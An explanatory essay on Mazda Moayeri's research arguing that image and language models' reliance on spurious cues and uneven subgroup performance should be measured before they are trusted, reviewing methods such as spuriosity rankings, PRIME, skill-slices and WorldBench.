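# Mazda Moayeri's case for measuring reliance on spurious cues before trusting a model

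## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Mazda Moayeri is a machine-learning researcher who studies why accurate models fail, especially how image classifiers reach right answers through unreliable clues. He did most of this work between 2020 and 2025 as a doctoral student under Soheil Feizi at the University of Maryland. His dissertation, *Trust through Transparency* (2025), draws on ten conference papers that he led and an eleventh on which he advised to make a case about when people should trust a model.

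Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as otter, cow or fire hydrant. Developers show a model many labelled pictures, the training data, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. They then run the model on labelled pictures they held back, the validation or test data. The model's average accuracy is the share of these pictures it classifies correctly, with every picture counting equally.

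This procedure does not mark which part of the picture is the cow. If most of the cows in the training data stand in pastures, a classifier may learn to answer "cow" when it detects grass. Moayeri explains in a footnote that such a classifier may then fail on the cows native to Corsica, which are often photographed on beaches. Grass is a spurious cue here, meaning a pattern that often, but not always, appears with the object and is not part of it. A core feature is a visual feature of the object itself, such as the cow's horns or the outline of its body. The same pattern can be core for one class and spurious for another, as flowers are for the classes daisy and monarch butterfly.

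The words "not always" matter in that definition because a grass detector would be a good cow detector if every cow stood on grass and nothing else did. The detector fails on the exceptions, and an average can make them very hard to see.

For example, suppose that 90% of the cow pictures in a test set contain grass. A classifier that gets 95% of those right, but only 65% of the pictures without grass, has an average accuracy of 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 65%, or 92%. A second classifier that gets 92% right both with and without grass has the same average, although the first makes errors seven times as often on pictures without grass as on pictures with it. To tell the two apart, someone has to score the pictures without grass as a separate subgroup, meaning a part of the test data that shares some property.

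The difference begins to matter under distribution shift, which *Building Reliable AI under Distribution Shifts* (An, 2025) defines as differences between training data and deployment data. If half of the cows stand on sand, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 80%, while the second's stays at 92%. Making exceptions rarer in the test set raises the first classifier's average accuracy without reducing its weakness. If they make up 1% of the test set instead of 10%, its average rises to 94.7%.

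Real models show the same pattern, though less starkly. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), which Moayeri co-authored, tested Llama-3.2, a model from Meta that takes both pictures and text. The model recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in pictures of a street with no hydrant as in pictures with neither a hydrant nor a street. The general difficulty of unusual photographs could explain the first result, but it explains the second less easily, because the street pictures contained the cue and no hydrant to recognise.

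### Five premises

Moayeri does not set the argument out in steps. The numbering here is a reconstruction, mainly from the dissertation's introduction.

1. Accurate models can rely on spurious cues.
2. Validation data usually share the training data's correlations, so average accuracy does not reveal this reliance.
3. The resulting failures surprise users and fall unevenly on groups of people.
4. Measurements by subgroup and by nameable concept (something a person can put into words, like "on a beach") can reveal these failures before they cause harm.
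5. Users should trust a model only as far as they know where it works.

The claim that accurate models can rely on spurious cues is the least contentious of the five, because it is only about whether this happens. Moayeri describes it as models being "right for the wrong reasons". In the introduction, he cites earlier studies in which accurate models lost much of their performance once researchers broke the correlations present in the training data. He adds his own results from image classification, which he picked partly because it is simple and models seem to do it well. Visual noise in the background of a picture sometimes damages a classifier's prediction more than noise on the object does. He calls such cases atypical but "surprisingly prevalent". For certain classes, classifiers still report the object after researchers have removed it from the picture.

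The premise about validation data holds because researchers typically draw training and validation pictures from the same distribution, so whatever appears with cows in one set probably appears with cows in the other. A classifier that uses grass to identify cows will score well on both, and the score provides what Moayeri calls "a false sense of security". A proper check needs pictures that show the cue without the object or the object without the cue. Collecting them costs money, and a tester must first know which correlation to break. This is hard to find out because the inner workings of most models are opaque, and both models and training sets keep growing.

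This premise covers two problems that need different remedies. If the validation set contains no cows off grass, regrouping its pictures cannot expose the weakness, and someone has to photograph cows elsewhere, such as on beaches. If it contains a few, as in the invented example, the evidence is already there but averaging hides it. Much of Moayeri's later work addresses this second problem by finding the exceptions in data that researchers already hold. There may be too few exceptions in one class to measure accuracy reliably. In a class with 100 test pictures, only ten might lack the cue. If a model's true accuracy on such pictures is 65%, the measured figure would typically be off by about 15 percentage points through chance alone. A single class can therefore mislead in a way that a pattern across hundreds of classes would not.

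Moayeri argues that the usual way of checking that a technology is safe, which is to think of the most likely failures and test for each, works badly for AI. General-purpose models have more uses than anyone can list in advance, and they fail in ways that people would not expect. Such failures "often go unnoticed until they cause harm". The claim that they also affect some people more than others needs separate support, since some failures, such as a classifier missing cows on beaches, do not harm any particular group.

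The dissertation's abstract gives two examples of failure: image classifiers do not recognise an otter out of water, and language models are nearly three times worse at recalling facts about Somalia than about Sweden. The first is a standard example of a spurious cue. The second is a disparity in factual recall, which Moayeri does not trace to any cue. The third premise therefore widens the subject from spurious cues to failure modes generally, meaning any describable kind of input on which a model does markedly worse than it does overall. The two subjects sometimes overlap. When Moayeri looked for spurious cues in a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, he found racial bias among the dependencies. In that case the unreliable cue and the disadvantaged group coincide, so little further argument is needed to get from the first two premises to the third.

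The fourth premise contains the dissertation's main aim, which is that to make a system reliable, people should first obtain "a concise and global understanding" of when it fails and when it works as expected. Moayeri says models now lack transparency both because people cannot read their internal workings and because standard evaluations leave the limits of their abilities vague. A user who learns that a model scores 92% still does not know whether it will work on their own pictures, or which kinds of picture it tends to get wrong. Scoring subgroups and nameable concepts most directly addresses this vagueness about limits. A farmer can learn from these scores that the classifier does badly on beach pictures without anyone knowing what happens inside the network.

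Models can fail in so many ways that Moayeri treats scale as a central requirement. He proposes using auxiliary models to label, sort or describe data so that people can examine the main model. Finding a subset of data on which the model is weak can also make repair easier, since tuning the model on that subset is sometimes enough. But one repair can interfere with another. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered slightly to cause errors, can increase its reliance on spurious cues. A developer who checks only for the weakness just repaired would miss this, which is a decent argument for a broad search.

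The ambitious part of the premise is the phrase "before they cause harm." Finding a weakness on a benchmark shows that the measurement detects something, but not that anyone would have found the weakness in time or acted on it. The introduction gives preventing harm as a purpose but describes no case in which this kind of measurement did so.

The introduction opens with a 2023 Pew Research Center poll that found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% more excited than concerned. Moayeri names reliability as one cause of the concern, though the percentages alone can't confirm that, since people worry about AI for many reasons. He argues that people find it hard to trust what they don't fully understand, especially when it fails unexpectedly, and that clarity about when a model is dependable "will foster greater trust".

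That last statement is a prediction about how people will react, but the argument needs the fifth premise, which is a rule about how they ought to behave. A public that trusted models more after reading a list of their faults might be trusting them too much. Warranted trust is trust justified by the model's actual reliability for the use in question. Moayeri asks only that AI's limits be clear enough for people to know when they can rely on it, not that every user understand it perfectly. For the detection of copied artistic styles, however, he makes transparency a strict requirement, because judges, lawyers and juries cannot use a finding that nobody can explain to them.

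### From hand annotation to automated search

The methods began with manual annotation. For RIVAL10, an image collection that Moayeri and three co-authors presented in 2022, paid workers annotated roughly 26,000 pictures in ten classes. They marked which of 18 visual attributes, such as wings, wheels or floppy ears, each picture contained, and outlined every attribute and the whole object. Applicants first had to pass a test on 20 pictures with known answers, then a test of their outlining, and about 5% of the pictures in the paid work were hidden checks. Such outlines let Moayeri corrupt the object and the background separately and compare the effects on a model, a measure he called relative foreground sensitivity. Hard ImageNet, from the same year, added outlines for classes in which spurious cues are especially strong. It also included a first ranking of pictures by how visibly those cues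 appear, and in 2023 the spuriosity rankings extended that idea across ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Ranking finds pictures that a dataset already contains, such as cows on beaches, so nobody has to collect new ones, but a person still had to judge which patterns were spurious.

Moayeri acknowledged this limit in *Towards Reliable Deep Learning via Efficient Interpretation and Intervention*, a talk he gave on 18 December 2023 as a preliminary step towards his doctorate. He said that interpretability methods are less useful because they scale poorly, often yielding qualitative insights that "require a human's review" (Moayeri, 2023). This bears directly on the fourth premise, because if a person must assess each possible failure, a search of a vast space will cover only the part that people have time for. He proposed automating more of the work with existing auxiliary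 models that uncover weaknesses, assess them and help to reduce them. This leaves less for people to review, but the results then depend on the auxiliary models' accuracy.

Work from 2023 and 2024 continued in this direction and extended beyond image classifiers. PRIME describes an image classifier's failure modes in words, skill-slices sort test questions by the skills they require, and WorldBench compares what language models recall about different countries. The January 2025 dissertation arranges all this work by theme, starting with close studies of spurious cues, then methods that scale, and then social applications such as geographic disparities and artistic copyright.

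*SpurLens*, first posted two months later, automated the step that the rankings had left manual. Hosseini and colleagues have the language model GPT-4 propose likely cues for an object, and an object detector then ranks pictures by how confidently it finds each cue. One reason they give for the new method is that the older one had found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. Classifiers may use no such cue for those classes, or the older method may have missed the cues they do use. Human annotators checked random samples of the detector's output and agreed with it about whether the cue was present 93% of the time on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 90% of the time on ImageNet.

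## Measuring how far a classifier relies on spurious cues

Average accuracy can't test the first two premises, so Moayeri began by adding noise to parts of pictures. If noise over the grass in pictures of cows lowers a classifier's accuracy more than noise over the cows does, the classifier must be relying heavily on the grass.

### Damaging the object or the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues ran this test using the object outlines in RIVAL10. They added random noise either to every pixel of the object or to every pixel outside it, at seven strengths, and repeated each test ten times. With about 5,000 test pictures, that came to 350,000 trials per model.

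To compare models, they defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Let F be a model's accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), B its accuracy with noise on the background, and M the mean of the two. Then:

RFS = (B − F) / (2 × min(M, 1 − M))

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, and negative when the reverse is true. The denominator is the largest gap possible between B and F for a model with mean M. A model that averages 95% under noise can have a gap of at most 10 points, so the raw gap would understate how much the location of the noise matters. If B is 80% and F is 60%, then M is 70% and the score is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33.

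Every model in the study was more than 90% accurate on the undamaged pictures. On average, noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise on the background. But the scores varied with a model's design and training, and adversarially trained networks had the lowest. The results also depended on the class. For several models, noise behind a ship or bird often did more damage than noise on the ship or bird itself. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the models highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in the cues they use.

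Moayeri, Singla and Feizi went further in *Hard ImageNet* and removed the object. They used 15 ImageNet classes, including ski, snorkel and hockey puck, for which an earlier search had found that a classifier's five most important features were all spurious. They painted the object grey, painted over the whole box around it to hide its silhouette too, or covered the box with a neighbouring patch. DeiT, a classifier choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, still named the missing object more than half the time under every method. This was several times its rate for the more ordinary classes in RIVAL10.

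A classifier of this kind must choose a class from its list even when the object is absent. If the skis are painted out of a picture of a skier on a snowy slope, "ski" may still be the best answer available. The test therefore shows that the background is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model ignores the object when it is there. When the researchers retrained DeiT's last layer to choose among only the 15 classes, it scored 97% on intact pictures and 80 to 84% with the object removed. The object contributed something, but accuracy without it was still far above the 7% expected from random guessing.

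Moayeri later turned against noise tests. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) criticizes them on three grounds, focusing mainly on the version used in *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), where adding noise over the fingers in pictures of band aids cut a classifier's accuracy on that class by about 42%. First, noisy pictures are unnatural, so a model may behave differently on them than on an ordinary photo of a cow on a beach. Second, the results change with the strength and type of noise. Third, comparisons between models are unfair because only some models are trained on noisy pictures. Relative foreground sensitivity partly addresses the third problem by correcting for a model's general tolerance of noise, but it doesn't address the first two.

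### Ranking natural photographs

Spuriosity rankings avoid the problem by sorting unaltered photographs. The method uses Singla and Feizi's procedure for discovering cues, which starts from a single adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training makes the network easier to interpret because heatmaps of what activates its neural features tend to follow shapes that people recognise. For each class, the procedure multiplies each neural feature's average activation by the weight connecting it to the class's score. The five features with the largest products contribute most to the network's answer.

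Crowdworkers then judge what each feature detects. They see the five pictures that activate it most, a heatmap for each, and a copy of each picture altered to exaggerate what the feature responds to. Five workers vote on whether the focus is the main object, a separate object or the background. If most choose a separate object or the background, the feature counts as spurious for that class.

Singla and Feizi had covered 232 classes. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. Of the resulting 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. They also released more than a million masks marking core and spurious regions across all the classes.

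Each picture then gets a spuriosity score for its class. Let rᵢ be the picture's activation on spurious feature i, μᵢ and σᵢ the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class, and n the number of spurious features the class has:

spuriosity = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Dividing by the standard deviation stops a feature with naturally large activations from dominating the score. Suppose a class has two spurious features. The first has a mean activation of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so a picture with an activation of 1.8 gets a standardised value of 2. The second has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the same picture's activation of 0.5 standardises to −1. The average is 0.5, which places the picture a little above the middle of its class although one cue is strong and the other is weak. The middle of a ranking can therefore be hard to interpret, but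 the ends are clearer. For otters, the highest-ranked pictures show them in water and the lowest-ranked show them on land.

The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation pictures of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so this compares the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Across the 357 classes, that makes 3,570 pictures at each end.

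Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models, and all of them were 10 to 30% less accurate on images without the spurious cues. This is the best evidence for the second premise, and for the part of the fourth about subgroups, because all of those images were already in the standard validation set.

The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models. Models also tended to have their large gaps in the same classes. The correlation between two models' class-by-class gaps averaged r = 0.69, where the maximum is 1.

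In 15.7% of classes the gap was negative, so models did better without the cue. In the car wheel class, an extreme case, the spurious cue is the body of a car, and average accuracy was 54.2% lower on the pictures where that cue was strongest. A car body is a core feature of several other ImageNet classes, so the models probably answered with a type of car. Nearly two-thirds of the spurious features were core for some other class. Many of the pictures behind the negative gaps show two objects and are labeled with the less prominent one, so a reasonable answer such as "car" can be marked wrong. In such classes the gap reflects a fault in the labels as much as one in the model. Negative gaps also offset positive ones in an average over classes, so the average can understate how much the cues affect a model.

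The procedure also works on smaller datasets, without repeating the adversarial training. The researchers kept the same network fixed and fitted only a new last layer to UTKFace, a set of face photographs not designed to test for spurious cues. They found that the classifier used a suit and tie as a cue for "male" and glasses as a cue for "Indian".

Rankings can also guide a repair. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures from each of the 357 classes. The gaps narrowed by 10 to 20%, while validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3%. Retraining on randomly chosen pictures from the same classes did not remove the bias. The earlier layers must therefore have already held useful information about the unusual pictures that the original last layer underused. Moayeri's dissertation later described the repair as having "no cost to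 overall accuracy", which slightly understates the loss.

### Other explanations for the gaps

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues reported that models' accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with their accuracy on shifted data. If that holds, a buyer could just pick the model with the highest average accuracy, and the second premise would be much weaker. Moayeri and colleagues found a similar pattern within ImageNet, where models that did better on high-spuriosity pictures generally did better on low-spuriosity ones too.

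They point to two exceptions: CLIP models, which learn from a much larger collection of captioned pictures, did better on low-spuriosity pictures than the trend predicted, and adversarially trained models did worse. (The paper's introduction swaps these two findings, but its results and appendix both report them as given here.) A more basic reply is that a strong correlation identifies the best model without showing how badly that model does when the cue is missing. The correlation also averages over classes, and the gaps differ most between classes.

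The objection about difficulty is harder to answer, because an otter on land may also be farther from the camera or partly out of frame. Hard ImageNet gives the objection some support, since its objects are smaller and less central than those in RIVAL10, and the standard cropping step sometimes removes them. Moayeri and colleagues treat small size as a likely reason why models rely on the background. That may be right, but a small object would also lower the accuracy of a model that ignored the background. The spurious gap does not control for size or position, so these could account for some of the 10 to 30%. The correlation of 0.69 doesn't rule this out, since pictures that are hard to read would cause many models to fail together.

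Difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the results. Noise tests compare two damaged versions of the same picture, which holds the object's size and position fixed. The background usually covers more pixels, but the RIVAL10 results were similar when the researchers adjusted the noise for the size of the region. The retraining result is also evidence against difficulty as the full explanation, because a new last layer could do little for an object too small to detect. The new layer might still learn to handle some other trait that low-ranked pictures share. Comparing accuracy on pictures matched for object size would be a more direct test.

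Another weakness is that a single network proposes the cues and a handful of crowdworkers decide which ones are spurious. For the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, workers labeled one feature spurious by a vote of three to two. Three thought it responded to the mountain or the background, and two thought it responded to the animal, which would have made it a core feature. If the majority was wrong, the ranking would sort pictures by how clearly they show the goat, and the resulting gap would not measure reliance on spurious cues.

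Moayeri and colleagues defend using one network by pointing to the correlated gaps. They also blurred, greyed out or scrambled the regions behind all 5,000 class-feature pairs, and the resulting accuracy drops in a ResNet-50 and a DeiT were correlated (r = 0.724). They add that an adversarially trained network relies more on spurious cues, so it is well suited to finding them. These are fair reasons to think that other models respond to the cues on the list, but they don't show that the list is complete, and the researchers say it isn't. CLIP models used without further training on ImageNet had the weakest correlation with the rest, so the list may apply least well to them.

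The boldest claim in the rankings paper is that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on its training method. However, apart from the CLIP models, all 89 had trained on ImageNet. The comparison varied the method while holding the data almost constant, so it can show that the method makes a limited difference but not how much a change of data would make. CLIP had trained on different data and was unusually robust, but it lost much of that advantage when the researchers fitted a new last layer to it using ImageNet. This hints that the data matters, but CLIP also differs in its training method, and the RIVAL10 study had found that the method affects how much a model uses the background. Separating the two explanations would require training the same kind of model on several datasets.

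### Multimodal models since 2025

The basic finding from 2022 still holds for multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, at least for those available up to mid-2026. It is harder to tell whether the effect is as large, because newer tests use different pictures and questions. The test by Hosseini and colleagues is closest to the original measurement. Using the SpurLens rankings, they ask models whether an object is present in pictures with and without it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO.

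| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Across the study's three image collections, recognition fell by 5.9 to 20.4 points when the cue was absent. These figures are somewhat inflated, because SpurLens tries many cues for each object and reports the one with the largest gap. Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps were larger than a random baseline would produce, but they warn against using the results to rank models.

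They also repeated the removal test from Hard ImageNet, this time with a question that a model could answer with "no". After they deleted the part of the input containing the object, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50% of the pictures with strong cues and 37% of those with weak ones, compared with 7% of the time on a blank picture. The forced choice therefore cannot account for all of the 2022 result. But the high rate with weak cues suggests that deleting part of a picture also confuses the model in other ways.

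Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 multimodal models on 124 spurious correlations, such as an umbrella leading a model to answer that a sunny day is rainy. Accuracy on synthetic pictures containing the cue was about 30 to 50 points lower than on ordinary questions. The researchers started from GPT-4o's mistakes and kept only cases in which the cue badly hurt at least one of three models, so the results show the effect strong cues can have, not how often models encounter them. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on these pictures from 43% to 58%, but Hosseini and colleagues found that similar warnings helped three other models much less. Further training worked better, raising one Qwen model's accuracy from 35% to 78% on correlations it had not been trained on, but its overall performance fell by about 14%, a much larger loss than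 the earlier repair of the last layer caused.

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) tested mainstream models on altered pictures and also found that they were misled, to varying extents, by objects that usually appear together. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models systematically struggle with objects in unusual combinations. But context can also help. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

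For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited an expected part out of each photograph, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and asked ten models whether it was visible. The rest of the aeroplane acts as the cue. On the original photographs, the models found the part at least 93% of the time. After the edit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly reported it missing in only 44% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 58% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 75%. Telling the models that an object detector had found nothing helped some of them, but most still scored below 75%. The collection has only 118 photographs, and Guo and colleagues present it as a diagnostic and leave open how common the failure is in practice.

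## Describing failures in words people can use

A person still has to look at the lowest-ranked otters in a spuriosity ranking and notice that they are on land. Users can compare any new picture with the description "otters on land", whereas they can't tell from a bare list of the model's errors whether their own pictures are similar. The fourth premise therefore needs concepts that people can name as well as subgroups with low scores.

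A phrase like this describes the images a model gets wrong but doesn't explain why. The classifier might miss otters on land because it relies on water, or because an otter curled up on a rock looks like some other animal. Either way, users can act on the description by not relying on the model for such pictures. A developer needs to know the cause, because each one requires a different fix.

### Searching for combinations of tags

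Older automated methods first grouped a model's mistakes, then looked for words to describe them. DOMINO (2022), for example, clusters pictures using the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them, then picks a caption for each cluster. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, ran DOMINO on an animal classifier, and its captions for hard pictures of foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". They trace the problem to the clustering. In the CelebA face photographs, the representations of two faces that shared at least five labelled attributes were farther apart than those of two random faces 34% of the time. A cluster can therefore contain a mixture of pictures that no single phrase describes.

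PRIME, which Moayeri co-authored and which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, starts with the words instead. An auxiliary model called RAM tags every picture with what it shows, such as "grass", "zoo" or "orange". The researchers drop the rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class. A search then tries every combination of up to four tags and records the classifier's accuracy on the pictures that have all of them. Let A be the accuracy on the whole class and A(S) the accuracy on pictures with every tag in the set S. The search reports S as a failure mode if:

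- at least a minimum number of pictures have all the tags (30 in the main experiment);
- A(S) is at least 30 percentage points below A;
- removing any one tag raises accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three tags and 2.5 for four.

The last condition keeps the descriptions short. If adding "outdoors" to a set of three tags doesn't make the pictures any harder, the search reports only the original three.

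The search found 132 failure modes in under five minutes on Living17, a collection of 88,400 pictures in 17 animal classes. In one, accuracy on apes fell from 86.23% to 41.88% when the tags "hang", "black" and "branch" appeared together. The table gives the results for apes in pictures the search had not used.

| Tags present | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| black | 73.21 |
| hang | 70.09 |
| branch | 69.23 |
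| hang, branch | 56.33 |
| hang, black | 56.25 |
| branch, black | 54.67 |
| hang, branch, black | 41.18 |

A tester who checked one attribute at a time would have seen a loss of roughly 13 to 17 points and missed most of the problem. The tags still don't explain the failure, because black apes on branches, like otters on land, may just be harder to see.

A search this wide will also turn up some groups that look bad only by luck. With 100 tags, there are about four million combinations of up to four. Suppose a combination makes no difference, so the classifier's true accuracy on those apes is still 86%. In a group of 30 pictures, measured accuracy would fall to 56% or lower about once in 70,000 tries, which over four million tries would produce dozens of false alarms. The real number should be much smaller, because most combinations never reach 30 pictures and the last condition removes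 others. Even so, a low score on the pictures used in the search isn't enough by itself to show that the classifier really does worse on a group.

Rezaei and colleagues therefore looked for the same tags in unseen pictures. About 86% of the 132 failure modes still showed a loss of at least 25 points, so luck can explain only a minority of them. But the losses shrank. For groups with three tags, the average loss was below 30 points in three of the four datasets, although the search had generally required at least 30. A reported failure mode is therefore probably real but somewhat milder than first measured.

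The test on unseen pictures can't detect consistent tagging mistakes, because RAM tagged those pictures too. When the researchers checked RAM by hand on 100 pictures of butterflies, about 87% of the tags it assigned were correct, and it found about 82% of the tags that applied. If its errors were independent, about a third of the pictures in a three-tag group would have at least one wrong tag. The classifier was almost 100% accurate on butterflies, so the check is weak evidence of RAM's accuracy on the pictures where failures occur.

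Random tagging errors mostly shrink the measured difference between hard and easy groups, so they are more likely to hide a failure than to create a false one. Consistent errors are worse because they can make the description wrong. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that "white" may refer to something in the background and not to the animal. In the class "cat", accuracy fell from 90% to 29% on pictures tagged "bengal tiger" and "walk", and to 50% on those tagged "zoo". RAM may have mistaken cats for tigers, but the "zoo" tag suggests that some of the pictures show real tigers mislabeled as cats, in which case the classifier would be right. A person reading the tags can at least suspect this, which would be harder with an unnamed cluster.

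The researchers also tested the descriptions without relying on RAM's tagging of the test pictures. They used ChatGPT to turn tags into captions and an image generator to make 50 pictures for each caption. The classifier did worse on pictures made from failure modes than on pictures made from easy combinations. This result supports the descriptions, though generated pictures may be unusual in other ways.

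One PRIME experiment also bears on the third premise, that failures fall unevenly on groups of people. The researchers trained an age classifier on CelebA to associate youth with women and old age with men. It recognised 80% of young people overall, but 32% of those tagged "beard" and 40% of those tagged both "man" and "microphone". Because the researchers had planted the bias, this is good evidence that PRIME can detect such a bias, but not that ordinary classifiers have one.

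PRIME uses only a model's answers. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, also examined its representations. They trained a single linear layer to convert an image model's representation of a picture into CLIP's representation of the same picture. Because CLIP represents text and pictures in the same space, a tester can then type "in a tree" and find the pictures whose converted representations are closest to that phrase. For the visual attributes in RIVAL10, the method had an AUROC of 0.8, meaning it ranked a picture with the attribute above one without it about 80% of the time. It also showed that the concept "indoors" is much stronger in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, than in ImageNet, which helps explain why ObjectNet is hard for models. Such a query can show that a representation contains information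 about trees, but not that the classifier uses it.

### Regrouping test questions by skill

Tags for visible content are less useful for language models. Two questions may both include a chart, but one requires reading a label and the other algebra. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues therefore grouped questions by the skills needed to answer them.

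The researchers asked GPT-4o to write a step-by-step solution to each question, using one skill per step and naming it at several levels of detail. For a question about sheet music, GPT-4o might name one step's skill "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". The researchers then extracted the names, merged near-duplicates and grouped all the questions that shared a skill into a "skill-slice", whichever benchmark they came from. From 46,000 questions in 12 benchmarks, they obtained about 128,000 different skill names. Most were too rare to be useful, but after merging, 332 skills had at least 100 questions each.

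The researchers use the solutions only to label the questions, not as a record of how GPT-4o or any other model reaches its answers. The method therefore avoids the dispute over whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal workings. Anyone can score another model on the same slices without access to its internals.

The three leading models in the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had average accuracies within 0.4% of one another, but their accuracy on particular skills differed by as much as 20%. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. The averages would have been almost no help to a law firm or a chemistry teacher choosing among these models in 2024.

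These findings depend on whether GPT-4o labelled each question with the right skills. The researchers tested this by having three other models act as checkers on a sample of questions. They mixed each question's listed skills with an equal number of random, unrelated ones to expose any checker that approved everything. The checkers judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's skills relevant and rarely approved the random ones. People who reviewed 640 skills found 95.7% of GPT-4o's relevant and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time. The labels were about as relevant on questions GPT-4o got wrong as on those it got right, which matters because hard questions separate strong models.

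The checks are good evidence that the listed skills are relevant, but not that the lists are complete. Moayeri and colleagues argue that missing skills do little harm if GPT-4o omits them at random. The omissions may not be random, though, since a model could be more likely to overlook a skill that it lacks.

A skill can also be relevant to a question without having caused the model's mistake. A model might fail questions on constitutional law because they contain long passages. To separate skills that occur together, the researchers turned single steps from the solutions into short probing questions, such as "What are the notes?" for a picture of sheet music. They did this for 60 skills, asked each question five times and counted how often a model contradicted itself. Models contradicted themselves more on skills where their slice accuracy was low (r = −0.675). This supports the slice results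 because the probing questions isolate one skill, although a model that repeats the same wrong answer will appear consistent.

Chance could also account for some of the differences, especially the largest. Two equally good models that each answer about 68% of questions correctly would typically differ by six or seven points on a slice of 100 questions if their errors were independent. The largest of 332 such differences could come close to 20 points. In practice, chance differences tend to be smaller, because models often fail on the same questions and many slices have far more than 100 questions. Moayeri's dissertation also marks which differences pass a significance test at the 1% level, though about three in 332 would pass by chance. The pattern in the differences is more persuasive, since nearly all of Gemini's greatest weaknesses concerned law while its strengths were in mathematics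 and science. But the law slices may share many questions, so they do not count as separate confirmations.

A better test is whether the skill scores help with new questions. The researchers sent each question to the model that scored best on that question's skills, as calculated from all the other questions. This raised accuracy by about 3%. Going by the paper's scores for each benchmark, weighted by size, using the best model for each benchmark would have gained about 1.5 points, roughly half as much, without any knowledge of skills. But the skills did help within a single benchmark. On MMLU Pro, a set of 12,000 difficult text questions, choosing a model by skill scored 62.9%, while the best single model scored 59.5%.

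### Unequal knowledge of countries

WorldBench, which Moayeri, Elham Tabassi and Soheil Feizi published in 2024, tests the third premise more directly. They asked 20 language models for 11 World Bank statistics about each country and compared the answers with the official figures. The nearly threefold gap between Somalia and Sweden that Moayeri cites is a ratio of average relative errors from this test. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income.

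The two objections to automated searches are weaker here. The World Bank had already sorted the countries by region and income, so no auxiliary model had to label them. The researchers also sorted countries into random groups, and for nearly all the models, the gaps between regions and between income groups were far larger than those between the random groups. But the best models had much lower errors than the average of the 20, so the threefold figure does not describe every model.

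More recent studies have found similar gaps with other kinds of question. *TiEBe* (2025) used more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions and found that models' recall correlated with national income and human development. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model tested was better at checking statements from the Global North than from the Global South. *ListQA* (2026) found the lowest scores on African and Asian content across all model families and sizes, but scores on South American content were among the highest, so wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern. North America accounts for 78% of the questions in *ListQA*, so poor results on Africa and Asia barely affect a model's average.

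The evidence that models perform unevenly across countries is therefore strong. It is less direct evidence of harm to people, because these tests vary the country in the question, not the person asking it. Someone in Sweden can ask about Somalia, though people in Somalia probably do so more often. The benchmarks don't measure who uses the models or what they do with a wrong answer. They also don't measure whether users find the errors surprising, which is the other half of the third premise.

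### Close scores in 2026

Newer models with similar average scores still have different strengths. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164.

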